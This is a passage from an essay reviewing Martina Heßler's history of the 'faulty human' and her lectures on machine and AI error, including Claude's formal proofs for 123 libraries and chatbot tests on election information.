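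The tow trucks also fit the image of Sisyphus, since someone has to collect the machine that replaced the driver. But this work, unlike his, makes progress, and if more towing meant fewer injuries, most people would accept it. Heßler would have a stronger argument if she asked why the choice is only between a human and an automatic driver. Deaths would also fall if people drove more slowly, or less. A history of how machines came to seem the only remedy can remind us of such options, but we would have to measure their effects to know which saves the most lives.

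How much this matters depends on what Heßler wants Sisyphus to do. The book closes by asking whether he is happy, as Albert Camus imagined him, or would be happier if he gave up the pursuit of more. According to the review in Goethe-Institut's *Is Digital Better?*, Heßler reaches the conciliatory conclusion that neither people nor machines are perfect but together they can cope, so things are more or less "okay". In the interview with Scharf, Heßler is more demanding and suggests leaving the stone where it is, which means stopping to ask whether we could leave the path of ever greater complexity and look for simpler solutions, or for ones that need no technology. Leaving the stone would do little harm at the hotel reception but could lead to deaths on the road, and the conclusion that things are "okay" does little to distinguish the two cases.

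### Objections from a fellow historian

Dorothea Schmidt, who reviewed the book in the review section of *Technikgeschichte*, admires its command of two centuries of talk about humans and machines. Her main objection is that it goes beyond Heßler's stated aim of tracing a way of thinking. It also claims that people have become prisoners of endless mechanisation, and quotations from engineers cannot establish that this actually happened. Schmidt doubts that we all live in the engine room. She cites David Edgerton, whose *The Shock of the Old* (2006) drew attention to how often old and new technologies exist side by side, and notes that the skilled trades remain an important part of the economy.

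I think this criticism is right, and it weakens the argument more than it first appears to. If people still rely heavily on old tools that they understand and can repair, then the spiral is a feature of only some technologies, and one would have to find out which. The car and the computer fit it well, but it is less obvious that a joiner's workshop does.

Schmidt also thinks Heßler neglects economic causes. Heßler explains the growing attention to machine faults by the growing complexity of the machines, which Schmidt accepts but finds too narrow. Schmidt cites the frequent technical failures at Deutsche Bahn, the German railway company, which she attributes mainly to years of cutting staff and maintenance to save money. Managers decide how often to inspect the points, however complex the machines are. If savings cause the breakdowns, the remedy is to hire more staff rather than to give up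 the Sisyphean effort.

Schmidt's last complaint is that readers often cannot tell who is speaking, and with what interest. When Ure praised factories that could do without skilled workers, he was in her view mostly repeating the propaganda of the machine manufacturers, and many promises about AI come from the companies that sell it. Heßler says that the idea of the faulty human came mainly from engineers and entrepreneurs, and concedes that some of the promises are advertising, but is more interested in the fact that people with nothing to sell went on believing them. Both historians can be right, but Schmidt's question is more useful for judging a particular promise.

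It applies to the crash figures too. Calculating crash rates requires mileage, which only a few operators publish, and the operators also write the accident reports. Jang had a language model read these reports and work out which vehicle had hit the other. Going by the recorded point of contact, the automated car had hit the other vehicle in 26 crashes. The model recognised only seven of them, because it tended to adopt the operator's framing.

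Heßler admits several limits in the introduction. The book concentrates on Germany, with glances at Britain and the United States, and Heßler expects that even a look at other European countries would have changed the story. Because the book traces long-term developments, it does not set out how the German Empire differed from National Socialism, for example, which Heßler leaves to specialist articles. It gives most attention to the second half of the twentieth century, and Schmidt notices a jump from Ure and Babbage to the 1970s. Since the most important early sources are British and much of the later evidence is West German, what looks like one tradition may partly be two. It is also unclear whether an engineer who wrote about removing people from production in 1938 meant the same thing as one who wrote about it in 1956.

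The jury of the Deutscher Sachbuchpreis nominated the book for the 2025 prize. In November 2025 the historians of technology at TU Darmstadt announced that it was also shortlisted for the Austrian science book of the year 2026.

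## What Heßler says about AI and machine error

In her lectures since *Sisyphos im Maschinenraum* appeared, Heßler has shifted her focus from faulty humans to faulty machines. She spoke about errors in digital technology in Bern in October 2025, in Trento that December and in Graz in May 2026. Most of her practical advice comes from her interview with Scharf in the German Design Council's magazine.

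### How errors became normal

In an earlier talk, Heßler criticised cultural scholars of technology for having treated breakdowns as the "dark side" of progress, sudden interruptions of machines that otherwise run smoothly. The University of Graz's *HFDT Brown-Bag Forum mit Martina Heßler* summarises the talk. Heßler argued that technical errors have become "normal" with microelectronics, digitalisation and AI. Developers know this, but much of the public does not, and nobody has written a history of technical errors that reaches the present.

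In the interview, Heßler dates the change to the 1970s and 1980s and attributes it to the spread of software and the growth of large technical systems. On large systems, Heßler cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, whose *Normal Accidents* appeared in 1984. Perrow studied plants in which many parts affect one another in ways the designers did not foresee, and one failure sets off the next before anyone can step in. In such plants, small faults, such as a stuck valve or a misleading gauge, will sooner or later combine into an accident. Extra safety devices do not always help, because they too can interact with the other parts.

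Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from how the system is built, even if one happens only every few decades. Heßler usually has more everyday failures in mind. Asked what had gone wrong lately, Heßler mentioned an app that refused a credit card's security code, an invoice form that offered only the category "company", and a computer that would not start because its battery was flat.

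Heßler thinks that, on the whole, we manage technology quite well despite its errors. Engineers have developed many ways to keep flawed systems reliable, and only people who still expect a perfect machine have reason to feel disillusioned.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

Heßler says in the same interview that software is always flawed. Until recently, few programmers would have disagreed, but Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) now gives them a reason to. Working with the company Theorem, Anthropic used its model Claude to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, collections of ready-made code that other programs use. Such proofs used to take experts years.

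According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), Anthropic's work began with existing "fuzz tests", which run a library on many odd inputs to try to crash it. Software converted these tests into exact specifications, and Claude then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could crash the test program. Such a proof covers every possible input within stated bounds, and a separate program, the proof checker, confirms each step. The proofs run to about 180 million lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the tests had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files, and sometimes had to repair the code before it could prove anything about it.

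Claude proved that certain single-threaded test programs, compiled for RISC-V processors, cannot crash with a memory error. The proofs do not cover larger inputs, other kinds of processor or library code that the test program never calls. They also mostly don't show whether a library gives the right results, although Claude separately proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib conforms to its published specification. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a checked proof verifies only its own model and specification, so the hard part is now choosing a good model and specification. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but does not feel great confidence on hearing that a system has been formally verified.

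Heßler's sentence is therefore too strong, because within those bounds these programs have no flaws of that kind. The hundreds of bugs do suggest that it fairly described most software before anyone attempted the proofs. The part of her claim that still holds follows from her own view that an error is a departure from some idea of what is right. A proof can establish that a program never departs from one written idea, but not that the idea was good. A developer could prove that the invoice form never crashes, and it would still offer only the category "company".

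### Errors that look like answers

In the part of the last long chapter of *Sisyphos im Maschinenraum* headed "Irren ist maschinell" ("To err is machine"), Heßler argues that AI no longer fits the ideal of the mechanical machine. People cannot predict what an AI system will do and cannot always recognise its errors, so they have to discuss again what a technological error is.

Heßler says in the interview that AI's errors are inherent in the statistical way it works. A language model composes its answer from words that are likely to follow one another, and it produces a false date by the same process as a true one. A chatbot that invents a date may therefore have no faulty part to find, whereas a mechanic could look for the worn part in a loom that tore the thread.

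Heßler's lectures are mainly about what people do not know. The University of Graz (2026), in its announcement of the 2026 lecture, calls it a truism that AI makes errors, but says that trust in AI is surprisingly high and many users do not check the results. Even those who check face the question of how they could know whether the AI was wrong. Fondazione Bruno Kessler's *Experts in malfunctioning?* (2025) summarises the Trento lecture's historical claim that ignorance of technological errors is a relatively new phenomenon and is taking a new form with AI.

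Machines failed for unknown reasons long before software. Railway engineers in the 1840s did not know why sound-looking axles suddenly broke, and they needed decades to understand metal fatigue. But they knew when an axle had broken, whereas people may not notice that software has gone wrong. Heßler and Scharf discuss the 1,440 "ghost teachers" of Baden-Württemberg, posts that stood empty while an administrative system listed them as filled. Heßler finds it remarkable that this went unnoticed for so long. She adds that sometimes even the developers cannot say what went wrong, as people already observed in the 1970s.

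Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, Dewey Square Group tested how often this happens with chatbots by putting voters' questions to seven of them for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, counts 151,872 answers so far. McQue (2026) reported the findings for NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. In October, 13.9 per cent of the answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Claude was wrong one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used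 its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the ordinary website.

In one answer, Claude gave voter registration deadlines for Michigan's 4th congressional district that were later than the real ones. A voter who relied on them could have registered too late, and a wrong date does not look wrong. This is the kind of error Heßler has in mind, although a voter could have caught it by checking the official deadlines.

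Another test is better evidence for Heßler's view. Schaul and Duncan (2026), in *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, had six chatbots write voter guides for addresses in every county of the United States. In one of the more than 3,000 guides, ChatGPT listed a Missouri Senate race that did not exist. The chatbots often went wrong because they cited websites that contained false information and seemed to have been produced with AI themselves. A user who checks such a citation finds the same false information there. Several small failures then combine, much as Perrow described.

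People who used printed mathematical tables in Babbage's day could not see the hundreds of human errors in them either. So hidden errors are older than both AI and software. The difference now seems to be that a machine makes the errors, while many of its users still expect a machine to be right.

Anthropic's models gave some of the worst voting answers, but they also wrote the proofs. A proof checker rejects false steps, so Claude had to try again until the proof was correct, but nothing comparable stopped it from giving a false deadline. Whether an AI's errors stay hidden depends at least as much on whether anyone can check its output as on the AI itself. The proof checker is an older kind of machine that follows fixed rules and gives the same result for the same proof every time. Heßler is right that AI has left this mechanical ideal behind, but engineers still make good use of that ideal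 to catch AI's mistakes.

Heßler wanted the Trento audience to distinguish errors from fake news, structural bias and discrimination. The distinction is sensible. A wrong deadline can be checked against the right one, whereas a program that sorts job applicants may accurately reproduce an employer's past decisions, which may have been unfair. Other cases, such as an outdated deadline, are harder to classify. The deadline was correct when published, but the election researchers still counted it as a chatbot error, which is surely what a voter would want.

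### Error literacy and visible machines

Heßler's main remedy is "error literacy", a public understanding of what kinds of errors machines make and why. With AI, people would need to know where the errors come from and roughly how the statistics behind them work. Heßler does not expect everyone to work this out alone. She recommends *Die KI war's* ("It was the AI") by Katharina Zweig, who explains how such errors arise and urges readers to weigh carefully where to use AI.

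Heßler seems to hold two views on how much of this literacy people already have. The American media scholar Lisa Nakamura once said that we have all become experts in malfunctioning, and in the interview Heßler agrees that dealing with errors makes people experts. The announcement of the Bern lecture, Universität Bern's *Expert:innen des Nichtfunktionierens?* (2025), is more pessimistic. According to it, the new era of error has brought new forms of not knowing and not understanding more than it has brought expertise, among developers as well as users. Both can be true, because people often learn to get round a fault, for example by restarting a computer, without learning what caused it.

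The voting figures suggest that a general understanding of AI would not be enough. According to the nonprofit's report, accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. A careful reader of Zweig would know that a chatbot can invent a date, but not that Claude was wrong about three times as often as ChatGPT. To learn that, the public needs repeated tests of particular products. Heßler does call for more openness about software errors, since the public rarely learns how they happened, and asks researchers and journalists to keep pressing for it.

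People also need to judge which errors matter. Heßler likes the French theorist Paul Virilio's idea of a "Museum of Accidents", which nobody has built. Visitors would see which failures belong to which technology, from railway crashes to nuclear accidents, and learn that many errors have no consequences. The chatbots' errors could have misled a voter in only 5.9 per cent of answers, well under half of those that were wrong or out of date.

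Heßler thinks designers should stop trying only to make technology as simple and pleasant as possible, and should make its "machineness" and fallibility visible. She doesn't think a line asking users to double-check everything is enough, but she leaves the alternative to the designers' creativity. This is difficult, because a chatbot that could reliably identify its wrong answers could usually avoid giving them. Designers could at least show how old a piece of information is. Her advice suits chatbots better than cockpits, because human factors researchers would recognise a risk in making machines more awkward to use. A pilot who has to struggle with the controls will make more mistakes.

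Heßler also wants machines to communicate in ways people understand without imitating people. Heßler's example is a delivery vehicle with cartoon eyes that blink. People readily humanise machines, and Heßler notices that they do it most readily when something goes wrong, as when a robot vacuum cleaner gets tangled in cables and needs help. Others get angry, and Heßler recalls an American who shot his computer in the backyard and won a good deal of sympathy. The words people use for AI's errors also humanise it. Saying that a chatbot "lies" or "hallucinates" makes it sound like a troubled person and doesn't help the listener understand the statistics involved.

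Heßler argues that companies should prepare for failures rather than promise that there will be none. After a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disrupted airports and hospitals in 2024, the company promised that it would never happen again. Heßler says nobody can keep that promise, and that the company should have explained how manufacturers and users can prepare for the next failure. CrowdStrike's software crashed when it read memory outside the permitted range, which is the kind of error that Claude's proofs ruled out for the test programs. A software company may soon be able to promise that one component will never crash in this way, but hospitals would still need a plan for other failures.

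Heßler's advice to look for something simpler, rather than add another machine to control the first, is aimed partly at AI, since Heßler thinks that AI and quantum computers have made machines harder than ever to understand. The proof checker is an added machine of this kind, and it works. But a voter in Michigan doesn't need a chatbot or a checker to find a registration deadline, because the election office publishes it.

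### Warnings of a takeover

In the first chapter of the book, Heßler mentions the warnings that machines might "take over". Heßler notes that a great many books have appeared on the subject, some of them apocalyptic accounts of a superintelligence that does nearly everything better than people. Heßler also cites writers who found the prospect less alarming. James Lovelock expected hyperintelligent machines to understand the Earth better than we do and so to treat it better. The novelist Daniel Kehlmann thought it might be reassuring if our successors behaved more sensibly than we have, though he would not want to live in their world.

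Heßler does not try to decide who is right, but considers it very important to ask what machines can do and what people should hand over to them, a question the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum raised in the 1970s. The book is about how the idea of the faulty human became so powerful, and Heßler leaves forecasts to others.

Elsewhere in the book, in a passage that the Goethe-Institut reviewer quotes, Heßler writes that people overload machines with expectations, as they do today with AI, which cannot live up to them. Heßler is right about the expectation that machines will be faultless, as the chatbots showed, but wrong about some very high expectations of what AI can do, since Claude has done work that used to take specialists years. The difference matters for the warnings too, because a machine does not have to be perfect to be dangerous. Someone who fears a takeover may well be thinking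 of a very capable system with a serious flaw, and we cannot judge how likely that is from the long history of belief in flawless machines.

### The factory that kept breaking down

Heßler's section in Darmstadt is now studying malfunction in the automated factory, where this research began. The project, which the Deutsche Forschungsgemeinschaft describes in *Cultures of malfunctioning*, has run since 2023. TU Darmstadt lists the historian Denis Ljuljanović as working on it.

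In 2011 the promoters of "Industrie 4.0" announced a revolution in manufacturing at the Hanover trade fair. Sceptics soon called it "CIM reloaded", after Computer Integrated Manufacturing (CIM), which had promised something similar from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s. People have since argued about whether Industrie 4.0 is a real break and why CIM failed. The Darmstadt project instead treats CIM as the start of one long, laborious attempt to connect factories digitally, with problems and setbacks throughout. Its historians ask what people had to put up with and repair before the technology worked, rather than what drives technology forward. They borrow the phrase "broken world thinking" for this approach from a 2014 essay by Steven Jackson.

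Research of this kind could answer part of Schmidt's criticism that quotations from engineers do not show what happened, provided it uses factory records. It also risks being one-sided, because historians who look for malfunctions will find them, and a factory can break down every week and still produce more than before. To judge whether the trouble was worth it, historians would also have to count the weeks when production went well.

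A conference on technology that does not work will take place in Darmstadt on 10 and 11 March 2027, and scholars from elsewhere can take part. TU Darmstadt published the call for papers in September 2026. Heßler is also preparing a book on the history of technological errors.
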